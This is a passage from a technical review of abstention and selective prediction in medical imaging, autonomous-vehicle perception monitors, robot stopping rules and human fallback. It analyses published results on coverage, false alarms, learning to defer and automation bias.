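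An existing conformal method looked safe on average but was much less reliable for one skin condition. With one of the models, BiomedCLIP, the set of possible diagnoses it gave contained the true one for 96.4% of accepted images in one of the new collections, but for only 77.0% of those showing actinic keratosis, a rough patch of sun-damaged skin that can become cancerous.

The paper's method, CALCoDe, looks for such weak diagnoses in labelled data from the original source, then uses a separate calibration set to give each its own, looser threshold. This raised the figure for actinic keratosis to 97.0%. CALCoDe was the only method tested that reached 95% both overall and for the worst diagnosis in all eight combinations of the four models and two new collections. Protecting only rare diseases would not have been enough, because the weakest diagnosis depended on the model and the new images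 and was not always rare.

CALCoDe first decides whether to refuse the image. It compares several scores, including energy and the distance to known images, and chooses the one that best separates right from wrong predictions on labelled data. It then refuses an image if very few images in a separate calibration set look at least as doubtful. However, the choice of score is still based on errors from the original clinic.

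The 95% figures do not show how useful the system is. A set that contains every possible diagnosis always includes the right one, and a clinic that accepts only single diagnoses would treat most of the enlarged sets as abstentions. The paper therefore reports separately how often the sets contain all diagnoses. Its formal guarantee does not cover the new collections, so the figures there are only measurements.

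### Why bad outlines were easier to catch

Some scores work poorly on segmentation. MSP did badly on the liver scans where pairwise surface Dice caught every failure, and Borges and colleagues found MSP worse than random ranking on two tasks. Even with five networks, the ensemble's voxel-by-voxel uncertainty missed 3 of the 13 internal failures on the liver scans and raised about three times as many false alarms as pairwise surface Dice. Both comparisons used the same outlines throughout, so they are good evidence that the way a score summarises the voxels matters.

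The liver test was also easier than one would expect from its 69 sites. The average mark was 4.47 for internal scans and 4.49 for external ones, so the model worked about equally well on both. The classifiers for skin lesions and tissue slides faced shifts that caused many more errors. The easier test can't be the whole explanation, though, because Zenk and colleagues saw clear drops in quality on several new sources, and pairwise Dice still did best.

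Another plausible reason is that an outline can be wrong in many more ways than a label can. If the only labels are benign and malignant, two networks that both misclassify a lesion must give the same label, so comparing their labels doesn't reveal the error, but two networks that both outline a liver badly will usually draw it differently. This is a conjecture, since none of these studies compared labels and outlines using the same images and networks. Networks can also make the same mistake in an outline, as five did on the kidney scan.

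The liver task also had no equivalent of a new class, since every scan was supposed to show a liver. Before drawing their sample, Bennett and colleagues removed scans that showed only part of a liver or were unsuitable for diagnosis. The study therefore did not test whether the five networks disagree on such scans, and a hospital that runs the model on everything its scanners produce would need another check for them.

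## Tests on vehicles, robots and remote sensing

In the medical tests, a rule judged one scan at a time, and a radiologist could later read any scan it rejected. A vehicle's perception system instead receives a stream of frames from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances and returns a cloud of points). Its object detector has to find every car, pedestrian and cyclist in each frame, draw a box around each one and give each box a confidence score. Frames can arrive 10 times a second, and the vehicle keeps moving between them.

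The detector can also miss an object. A missed pedestrian has no box or score, so there is no prediction to reject. A rule can catch this error only by rejecting the whole frame or a region of it.

### What each kind of monitor can detect

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a network during operation. The simplest kind uses an object detector's own confidence scores. It can flag a bounding box with an uncertain label, but not a missed object or a confident mistake.

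Other monitors use the detector's internal features, which describe the whole scene and may indicate that the detector is likely to miss an object. An OOD monitor compares these features with those from the training data, so it can flag an unfamiliar scene but tends to overlook errors in familiar ones. Developers can instead train a second network on past failures, which works as long as new failures resemble the old ones.

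A monitor can also check whether successive frames are consistent. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, a survey by Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), describes a method in which a tracker links each object's bounding boxes over time, and a gap in the track suggests that the detector missed the object. This catches a cyclist whom the detector loses for two frames, but not one it never finds. It can also raise a false alarm when a cyclist has gone behind a truck.

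Finally, a monitor can compare what separate networks find in the camera, lidar and radar data. If low sun blinds the camera, the radar still measures distances. But a disagreement does not show which sensor is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the vehicle's own motion, then suspecting the sensor that differs more from the prediction, though this only helps if the earlier frames were right.

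Some faults also go undetected when sensors are compared with one another. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a badly calibrated sensor can put objects in the wrong place while each sensor still appears to work normally, and that software can freeze or delay frames before the system combines them.

Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) conclude in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* that no single monitor covers all the risks. Some robots can avoid part of the problem with safety checks that need no learned perception. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give the example of an industrial robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. This check would be impractical for a car in traffic, because the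 car would stop for every object.

### Two tests on missed objects

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, directly tested whether a monitor can detect when an object detector has missed something. They ran a lidar detector on nuScenes, a collection of 20-second driving scenes. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed any road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long in front of the vehicle, meaning that it placed no box within 3 metres of that road user. This happened in 918 of the 6,019 test frames.

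Their monitor summarises the detector's features in each frame with simple statistics, such as averages and maximums. A small network trained on labelled errors then uses four successive summaries to estimate whether the current frame contains a miss. Its error AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 when it used only the current frame. An OOD-style score, the distance to training frames without errors, reached 0.617. The detector's highest confidence score did worse than chance, at 0.436, probably because crowded frames contain both more misses and more objects that the detector detects easily.

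The table shows the best monitor's coverage and selective risk, calculated from its published rates. Selective risk here is the share of accepted frames that contain a miss.

| Error frames caught | Good frames rejected | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no monitor) | 0% | 100% | 15.3% |
| 50% | 23.9% | 72% | 10.6% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 45% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 21% | 3.6% |

To get the risk below 4%, the vehicle would have to reject nearly four frames in five. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as one signal among several, not as a safety mechanism on its own. Some of the misses they counted would not be dangerous, because a parked car in the corridor counts even if the vehicle would pass it safely. The gain from using several frames is small and may not hold elsewhere, since the test covers one detector and 150 scenes.

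In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) got much better results on everyday photographs. Their monitor compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images. It learns from images with known misses to turn both sets of features into vectors that point in similar directions when the detector has found every person and in different directions when it hasn't. The cosine of the angle between the vectors is the confidence score.

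With the new monitor's threshold set to reject 5% of the images in which the detector missed no one, the detector found 84.5% of the people in accepted images, compared with 64.3% in all images. The monitor's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.929. Three OOD scores computed from the detector's features had AUROCs of only 0.525 to 0.543, and using them to reject images raised the share of people found by about one percentage point. The comparison favours the monitor because it learned from error labels and these scores did not. But simpler networks that used the same labels and only DINO's features raised the share of people found to only 69.1%.

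The monitor helped much less on unfamiliar images. It raised the average share of people found from 29.1% to 34.2% across cartoons, sketches, tattoos, bad-weather scenes and other unusual images. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for new kinds of image as well, but its results contradict this. The images of rain, snow and fog were the closest to driving. On these, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in images the monitor accepted.

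### How often camera and lidar miss the same object

Comparing sensors works best when they fail on different objects. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of objects that both detectors would miss if their misses were independent.

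| Distance | Both found it | Only camera | Only lidar | Neither | Neither, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Comparing the two detectors could reveal the 31.0% of objects that only one of them found, but not the 31.2% that neither found. At every distance, both detectors missed the same object more often than they would have if their misses were independent. Within 10 metres, multiplying their miss rates gives 2.9%, a little over half the true rate at which both missed an object.

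The 31.2% figure overstates the danger, because many of these objects were far away and Cao and colleagues counted an object as missed if the detector's box overlapped too little with the true one. The figures also depend on which two detectors they chose. The share that both detectors missed was higher for the least protected road users, at 37.1% of pedestrians and 46.0% of bicycles, than for cars, at 23.0%.

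### Bad weather and faulty sensors

Bad weather can degrade several sensors at once. Rain on a camera lens blurs the image, while raindrops in the air reflect the lidar's laser and add false points. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) simulates such faults in Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and searches for cases that lead to safety violations. Rain on both the lens and the lidar produced an average of 38.7 violations per search run, compared with 0.2 for mist. Electromagnetic interference with the lidar alone produced 87.4, while a change in lens brightness produced 0.5. Apollo therefore seems to have relied heavily on its lidar, and a working camera often failed to make up for a faulty lidar. Because the search looks for violations, the counts are a poor guide to how often they would occur on real roads.

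Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested abstention under simulated rain, fog, snow and motion blur. As the disturbance grew, the share of rejected inputs rose, as it should, from 13.5% to 63.4%. They report an AUROC of about 0.99 for identifying unreliable predictions, but this figure is hard to interpret because their formula for the score uses the probability of the true label, which can't be above 0.5 when the prediction is wrong. If the AUROC comes from that score, it depends on knowing the true label, which a vehicle wouldn't.

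The conformal part of the method did less well. Its sets of labels were meant to contain the true label at least 90% of the time, but on lidar-style data the paper claims only that they did so more than 84.5% of the time. A shortfall would be expected when the weather changes after calibration. The test also shows little about road scenes, because the classifiers labelled single objects from general collections such as CIFAR-100.

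### Objects that the network has no class for

Road-scene anomaly segmentation marks the pixels of objects outside the training classes, such as a dog on a road when the network was trained only on vehicles, people and street features. Researchers compare methods mainly on the benchmarks Fishyscapes (2019) and SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021). Both still appear in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

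Results on these tests have improved greatly. *OoDDINO* (2025) compares methods by average precision, which summarises what fraction of the flagged pixels are truly anomalous as the threshold changes. On the Lost & Found part of Fishyscapes, average precision was 40.3% for softmax confidence, 70.6% for the 2023 method on which OoDDINO builds, and 93.1% for OoDDINO.

Average precision is more informative than AUROC here because anomalous pixels are rare. On Static, the other part of Fishyscapes, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.93 but an average precision of only 26.8%. At thresholds that caught 95% of anomalous pixels, softmax confidence also flagged 23.3% of ordinary pixels, while OoDDINO flagged 0.27%, which is still about 5,400 pixels in an image of two million. If the wrongly flagged pixels are scattered, a simple filter can remove them, but if they form one patch, the vehicle may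 brake for an object that doesn't exist.

Some of the test sets are very small. RoadAnomaly, a forerunner of SegmentMeIfYouCan, has 60 images. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) reports average precision on those images of 95.2% for OoDDINO and 50.0% for its own best method, which needs no extra training. A few difficult images could change these figures noticeably.

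The tests also leave out mistakes on familiar classes. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that the Fishyscapes team removed images whose anomaly was a bicycle or a child, presumably because the network already has classes for them. A method could therefore get a perfect score without helping when the detector overlooks a child.

### Satellite images from other regions

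Satellite classifiers rarely have to decide within a fraction of a second, but they are used on images from new regions, seasons and years. The WILDS benchmark measured how much accuracy they lose on such images, but not how well they abstain. The land-use classifier mislabeled 67.2% of the images from Africa and 44.7% of those from the Americas, so even a perfect failure detector would have to reject that many.

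A real confidence score would do worse, since *Beyond Accuracy* found that models for satellite images stay confident in their wrong predictions as the disturbance grows. Satellites photograph the same place repeatedly, so an analyst could compare labels from different dates, as a vehicle's monitor compares frames. But a correct label may change when someone builds on a field, and the comparison would miss an error that recurs on every date.

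### False alarms per hour

A false alarm rate that looks low for medical scans can be far too high for a vehicle. A vehicle that processes 10 frames a second processes 36,000 an hour. A monitor that wrongly rejects 0.1% of them raises about 36 false alarms an hour if the frames are independent. Passengers would be unlikely to tolerate a car that braked at every alarm.

The usual remedy is to act only after several successive alarms, but this delays the response to real errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle approaching a stopped car. The vehicle's tracker loses the car after the detector has missed it in 9 successive frames. Another 5 misses lead to a crash, so the monitor has 14 frames in which to react. Suppose the monitor recognises each miss with a probability of one half, again independently.

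| Successive alarms required | False alarms | Average wait for a real alarm | Real alarm within 14 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 an hour | 0.2 seconds | 99.99% |
| 2 | 1 in 28 hours | 0.6 seconds | 94% |
| 3 | 1 in 28,000 hours | 1.4 seconds | 65% |

Requiring three alarms almost eliminates false ones, but the monitor then fails to react in time in about a third of these cases. An alarm on the fourteenth frame would also come too late to brake, since a car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres in 1.4 seconds.

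The false alarms would fall much less than the table suggests, because successive frames show almost the same scene. A shadow that triggers the monitor in one frame will probably do so in the next. If false alarms came in runs of five frames, the 36 an hour would form about seven runs, and a rule that waits for three successive alarms would still respond to all seven. Real errors also persist across frames, so a monitor that misses an error in one frame is likely to miss it in the next. Engineers therefore need to measure alarm rates on continuous drives, not on separate images.

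A vehicle can also hold off on stopping until two sensors show a problem. The racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) compares each measurement with a predicted value. It makes an emergency stop if its satellite and lidar positioning both deviate beyond a critical limit. A smaller deviation in one of them only puts it into a degraded mode. This avoids stopping for one faulty receiver, but the car keeps driving if only one position is critically wrong.

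Monitors that predict collisions leave more time to respond. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained one on simulated drives with Apollo. It takes 2.49 milliseconds per prediction and gives a median warning of 2.8 to 4.2 seconds, or 28 to 42 frames at 10 frames a second. At the 5% false alarm rate used in the evaluation, it would falsely flag up to 1,800 frames an hour, so a vehicle would need to use some of the warning time to confirm each alarm.

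### A robot that learns when to stop

A robot's actions change what it encounters next, so one wrong action can lead it into situations it wasn't trained for. The risk grows when the dynamics change, meaning the same action has a different effect, as steering does on ice. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study a robot that imitates an expert and may stop partway through a task.

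The robot learns from recordings of the situations the expert met and the actions the expert took in the training environment, but it has only the situations from the new environment. For example, a company might record steering and braking in its own cars but have only dashcam videos from another city.

The algorithm, SeqRejectron, extends the Rejectron algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues from single predictions to sequences of actions. Its simplest version works as follows.

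1. Find all the policies (rules that choose an action in each situation) that match every recorded expert action.
2. Pick one of them to control the robot.
3. Use the recordings from the new environment to pick a small group of the other policies as validators.
4. Let the robot act while all the validators agree with its chosen action, and stop it at the first disagreement.

The guarantee relies on the expert's policy being among those that match the recordings. That policy can't be identified, so the algorithm picks validators that will usually disagree with the robot's policy before any given candidate does. A symmetry argument shows why a small group is enough. If one draws $K$ validators and one further policy at random from the same distribution, the probability that the further policy disagrees before all the validators is at most $1/(K+1)$, or 5% with 19 validators.

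The robot therefore nearly always does what the expert would have done until it stops. The theorem limits both how often it stops in the training environment and how much worse than the expert it performs in the new environment before stopping. The number of recordings needed does not grow directly with the length of the task, whereas applying Rejectron separately at every step would require a number that grows with the square of the length.

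The guarantee still requires many recordings. With a million candidate policies, about 39,000 recordings of each kind are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the robot stops in at most 10% of training runs and that its extra loss in the new environment is at most 35% of the maximum possible. A neural network has far more than a million possible settings.

A more important assumption in practice is that the expert responds to the same situation in the same way in both environments. A good driver brakes earlier on ice, so the description of the situation has to include the ice. Goel and colleagues also cover imperfect candidates and different experts in the two environments, but the guarantee weakens if no single candidate behaves much like the experts in both environments.

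The robot also needs recordings of an expert in the new environment before it goes there. The paper's example is a car that has learned to drive only in dry weather and pulls over in a blizzard. The guarantee would apply only if the developers already had recordings of an expert driving in such a blizzard. If the robot's input is a list of detected objects and a pedestrian is missing from it, the pedestrian is missing from every validator's input too, so the validators may all agree on a dangerous action.

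The basic guarantee does not account for what happens after the robot stops, although stopping on a motorway can be dangerous. A second version assumes that the expert then takes over. It accounts for the whole task, including the harm of handing over in a situation that is hard to recover from.

Goel and colleagues tried the idea on LunarLander, a simple simulated landing task. The training environment had no wind, and the new one had a sideways wind and a stronger initial push. They used 30 recordings from each environment and three validators. Because the policies choose actions at random with certain probabilities, the robot adds up small disagreements over time and hands over to the expert when the total passes a threshold. With a disagreement of 0.05 per step and their recommended threshold of 2, the handover happens at step 41.

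Over 20 trials, the robot rarely handed over without wind and did so much more often in wind, which improved its landing scores. However, the trials replaced the selection of validators with a simpler method that the theorem does not cover. At a threshold of 2, the theorem's limit on how far the robot's behaviour can differ from the expert's also exceeds the largest possible difference, so it guarantees nothing. The trials are evidence that disagreement between policies can reveal changed dynamics in a simple simulation where the robot knows its position and speed exactly.

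## What happens to the inputs the classifier rejects

Abstention turns a possibly wrong answer into no answer. The patient still needs a diagnosis, and a vehicle whose camera has become unreliable is still moving. Most of the tests described so far stop at the moment of rejection. They count an error as caught once the rule has withheld the label, and do not check whether the radiologist then read the scan correctly. (RadLE 2.0's index of how well chatbots refer difficult cases to a specialist has the same limit.)

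A radiologist's correct reading of a rejected scan resolves only that case. If a new scanner is causing the errors, the classifier will keep misreading scans at about the same rate, and radiologists will have to keep stepping in. Fixing the underlying problem takes a further step, such as retraining the classifier on the rejected cases.

### Total error and the break-even point

Let $e_F$ be the fallback's error rate on the rejected inputs. The error rate of the whole system, classifier and fallback together, is

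$$P(\text{wrong and accepted}) + P(\text{rejected})\,e_F.$$

Of the 1,000 scans in the hospital example, the rule rejects 150 and accepts 45 that the classifier misreads, so the total number of errors is $45+150\,e_F$. Without abstention, the classifier misreads 100 scans.

| Radiologist's error rate on rejected scans | Silent failures | Radiologist's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 0 | 45 |
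| 10% | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| 36.7% | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| 40% | 45 | 60 | 105 |

The break-even point, 55/150 or 36.7%, is the classifier's error rate on the rejected scans. In general, abstention reduces total error exactly when the fallback is more accurate than the classifier on the rejected inputs, because errors on the accepted inputs are the same with or without abstention. A better confidence score raises the break-even point because it concentrates the classifier's errors among the rejected inputs.

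This formula should use a radiologist's error rate on the rejected scans, not their average error rate. The rejected scans include blurred and ambiguous ones, which people also find hard, so a radiologist who misreads 5% of all scans may misread a much larger share of the rejected ones.

Reviews also cost money and delay the diagnosis. Let $L$ be the cost of an error, $c$ the cost of a review and $d$ the cost of the delay to one patient. If $e_C$ is the classifier's error rate on the rejected inputs, abstention pays only when

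$$e_F < e_C - \frac{c+d}{L}.$$

If an error costs 1,000 euros and a review costs 50, as before, the break-even point drops from 36.7% to 31.7%. If each delay costs another 100 euros, it drops further, to 21.7%.

### The case that detection is enough

A defender of abstention can argue that, wherever a competent fallback exists, knowing that the classifier may be wrong is enough to prevent harm, even if nobody knows the right answer in advance. For example, if a radiologist read every scan before the hospital bought the classifier, a patient whose scan the classifier rejects gets that same reading and is no worse off than before.

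Sending rejected scans to a radiologist corrects most of the errors that the rule catches. A radiologist with a 10% error rate would correctly read about 50 of the 55 rejected scans that the classifier misread, but would misread about 10 of the 95 that it had right. The 45 silent failures would remain, because the radiologist never sees those scans. The benefit also depends on radiologists reading rejected scans as well as they would if the hospital had no classifier, and on someone being free to read them in time.

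### Choosing cases by who is more likely to be right

Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to abstaining, so it ignores how well the person taking over would do on a particular input. Methods for learning to defer take that person's accuracy into account. In the simplest version, the system hands over an input $x$ when

$$P(\text{person right}\mid x) > P(\text{classifier right}\mid x).$$

The system assigns each scan to whichever is more likely to be right about it, the classifier or the radiologist. If the classifier has only a 70% chance of being right and the radiologist has a 60% chance, the classifier keeps the scan. The radiologist gets the scan even when the classifier has a 90% chance of being right, if the radiologist's chance is 98%. Developers estimate these chances from past cases for which they have the classifier's answer, the radiologist's answer and the correct answer.

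The choice of method can greatly change how many cases clinicians have to review. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added information about the model's uncertainty to a learning-to-defer algorithm. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the original version deferred 69% of patients and the new one 36%, with the same F1 score of 0.96.

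*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a Google system that defers some of a diagnostic model's cases to clinicians. It uses only the model's confidence score, so it works with models that a hospital cannot modify. From past cases, CoDoC estimates how well the model and the clinicians do at each score, and it defers in the range of scores where the clinicians do better. It smooths these estimates because confirmed cancers are few. Developers choose how much weight to give missed disease relative to false alarms.

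The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. In the UK, two people read each mammogram and a third opinion may settle the result. When CoDoC deferred to this full process, it found about as many cancers as the process did alone (68.3% against 67.6%), and the false-positive rate fell from 3.9% to 3.1%. The number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. (The abstract puts the drop in false positives at 25%, but these rates give about 20%.)

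The tuberculosis results show why the break-even point depends on the rejected cases. Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial systems on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, and all five were more accurate overall than the radiologists. Deferring some cases to those radiologists still reduced false alarms for three of the systems without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, but it brought no gain for the other two. Even when the researchers used the test data itself to choose up to ten ranges of scores, which should give an unrealistically good result, deferral barely improved on those two systems alone.

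All of these results come from simulations, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The researchers combined the model's answers with existing readings by clinicians, who had not been told that a model had declined to answer.

### How people respond when a classifier abstains

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether telling people that a model has deferred changes their answers. They asked 198 people online to judge whether camera-trap photographs from the Serengeti showed an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that a confidence rule had rejected, and the model was right about half of them. The screen showed the model's prediction, a notice that the model had deferred, both, or neither.

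People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw no message and 61.9% when they saw only the notice. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy. On photographs that the model had misclassified, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The experiment also shows that people's average accuracy can be a poor guide to their accuracy on rejected images. Individual volunteers who had labelled the wider collection were wrong about 4% of the time, while participants in the experiment were wrong on about 40% of the rejected photographs. The two groups were different people, but the rejected images were also much harder, and people tended to fail on the same ones as the model. They were right on 66.3% of the rejected images that the model classified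 correctly and on 50.5% of those it misclassified. Outside the experiment, the model was right on 57.7% of the images it rejected. With that mix of correctly classified and misclassified images, people would be right on about 60%, so handing the images to them would raise accuracy by only about two percentage points.

Clinicians responded less well to a deferral notice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians to treat written cases of acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient can have several at once. An AI model gave a separate prediction for each cause. About half the clinicians saw every prediction. For the others, the system used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed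 a message saying that the model deferred to them.

The table covers only the decisions for which the system would withhold the prediction.

| | Right decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld, with notice | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still left more patients untreated than when they worked alone. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the notice as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Clinicians may also have given more weight to the causes whose predictions they could see.

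Everyone did the three cases without AI first, which weakens the comparison with clinicians working alone. Tiredness or haste later on could have contributed to the increase in missed treatments that the table shows for both AI groups. The comparison between the two AI groups is sounder because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. It provides no evidence that withholding wrong predictions reduced missed treatments.

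The difference in accuracy between working alone and receiving the notice was not statistically significant. If it is real, simulations like those of CoDoC are too optimistic. On 150 rejected scans, an extra error rate of 7 percentage points would mean about 10 more errors than the simulation predicts. Experience with such tools may help, since the rate of missed treatments was only 2 points higher with the notice than without AI among clinicians who had used them before, and 13 points higher among the rest. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older people, and the study was too small to test the difference between the groups.

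A conference study of mammograms had a better result with software that marks each prediction as a reliable positive, a reliable negative or uncertain, and advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement in uncertain cases. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an average sensitivity of 95% with this guidance (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. The article does not give the number of readers or cases. Only 66.4% of the unassisted readers' negative findings were right, so the test set must have contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does. The study also compared whole systems, so the gain may come mostly from the cases marked reliable.

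### Breast screening with fewer human readers

Several recent studies tested ways of dividing work between software and radiologists on whole screening populations. They refer cases that the software rates as risky or that readers disagree on, rather than low-confidence cases. Even so, software that is only allowed to clear low-risk mammograms works much like a selective classifier whose only permitted answer is "normal".

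A Spanish trial used software this way during actual screening of 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Under the AI strategy, no radiologist read the mammograms that the software rated as low risk, and two radiologists read each of the others with the software's help. The trial's abstract, published by the French Institut national du cancer (2026), reports that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detected cancers rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women.

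The share of women whom radiologists recalled for further tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. In 1,000 women, that is about seven more recalls for one more cancer detected. Allegretto says the increase stayed within the trial's limit, but according to the abstract it did not.

This is good evidence that a competent fallback can make partial automation work. However, the detection rate excludes cancers in mammograms that nobody read, which are found only at a later screening or when symptoms appear. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations that gives some idea of their number. Sending only high-risk examinations to a radiologist could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Those cancers would be silent failures however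 good the radiologists were, because no radiologist would have read the examinations.

The fallback can also undo a correct detection. In a British study, 22 readers working in pairs settled 8,732 cases in which the usual readers, or one reader and an AI system, had disagreed or recommended a recall. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) reports that replacing the second human reader with AI gave similar accuracy overall and would need about 46% fewer human readings. The pairs removed many false alarms, but they also overruled the AI system on 93 cancers that it had correctly flagged. Most of these cancers were found between screenings or at the next one, and were hard to see on the original images.

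In a separate trial at 12 screening sites, the AI reading was ready after a median of 17.7 minutes, while the first human reading took more than two days. That delay matters little in a programme that screens women every three years, but it could make the rejection useless in a case of suspected stroke.

### When rejected cases overwhelm the fallback

A classifier's benefit can disappear at a new site because so many cases are sent back to human readers. When CoDoC deferred to a single reader, it sent 15% to 34% of British mammograms to that reader, depending on its settings. At an American centre whose patients were not in the diagnostic model's training data, the model's accuracy fell and about half the mammograms went to a reader, even after Dvijotham and colleagues had tuned the deferral rule on local cases. The combination was still more accurate than the reader or the model alone. The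 reader there may have been unusually accurate, because they could also consult tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, when deciding whom to recall.

In the hospital example, the rule rejects 7.5% of scans from the familiar machine and 45% from the new one. Suppose the hospital takes 100 scans a day and its reader can review 20 on average. If scans arrive at random and reading times vary, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from rejection to diagnosis as

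$$\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}\text{ days},$$

where $\mu$ is the number of scans the reader can review in a day and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive. With 15 rejected scans a day, the average is a fifth of a day. With 19, it is a full day. If half the scans come from the new machine, about 26 a day need review and the backlog grows by 6 every day, reaching 120 after 20 working days.

Lowering the threshold would clear the queue but cause more silent failures. The alternatives are to hire more readers or to send these patients elsewhere. In a clinic that bought the classifier because it has no radiologist, a patient whose scan is rejected may get no diagnosis.

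### Unequal abstention

Rejections and silent failures can both affect some patients more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied how abstention changes accuracy for different groups in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five datasets of photographs, texts and chest X-rays. Average accuracy rose in all five as the classifiers answered fewer inputs. The groups with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others, and some lost accuracy.

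In the X-ray task, the classifier had to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does worst on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis. It makes many of these errors with high confidence, so raising the threshold does not remove them. Jones and colleagues also prove that if a classifier is wrong more than half the time on a group, abstention lowers its accuracy on that group at every threshold, under certain conditions on the spread of confidence values.

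To judge whether a rule treats groups evenly, Jones and colleagues compare it with a reference that accepts the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them at random from all groups. In the hospital example, the rule accepts 805 of the 900 right readings and 45 of the 100 wrong ones. The reference would accept 125 right and 27 wrong readings from the new scanner, a selective risk of 17.7%, compared with 27.3% under the actual rule. On the familiar scanner, the rule does better than the reference, with 2.0% against 2.6%. The real classifiers in their study also did worse than the reference for the least accurate group. The gap nearly closed when they trained the classifiers to be about equally accurate for every group, which requires knowing each training example's group.

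Jones and colleagues leave open whether unequal coverage is itself unfair. That depends on the fallback. If a radiologist reads the rejected scans and errs on 10% of them, a patient from the new scanner is better off rejected, because the classifier misreads 27.3% of the scans it keeps. But if patients wait weeks for the radiologist, rejection may be the greater burden. CoDoC deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the diagnostic model raised more false alarms than the human reader did. This removed much of the model's disadvantage, so an equal abstention rate for all ages would have been worse for these women.

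### Driver takeover and safe stops

A vehicle has to act within a second or two, whereas a rejected scan can wait in a queue. The engineering body SAE International, in its standard J3016, classifies automated driving partly by who provides the fallback. At level 3, the system drives until it reaches conditions it cannot handle, then signals the person in the driver's seat to take over. At level 4, the system itself must be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal-risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue.

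A takeover needs more warning than most perception errors allow. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the system begins to stop the car by itself, with braking of no more than about 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds and another 160 metres while it brakes. During that time it still depends on its own perception. (The regulation requires an immediate emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent.)

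A takeover request therefore suits conditions that the system can recognise well ahead, such as the end of a motorway. It could not help in the earlier example of a stopped car, where the vehicle had only 1.4 seconds to react. The radiologist can study a rejected scan for as long as it takes, but a driver who has been reading must look up, work out where the other vehicles are and choose an action while the car keeps moving.

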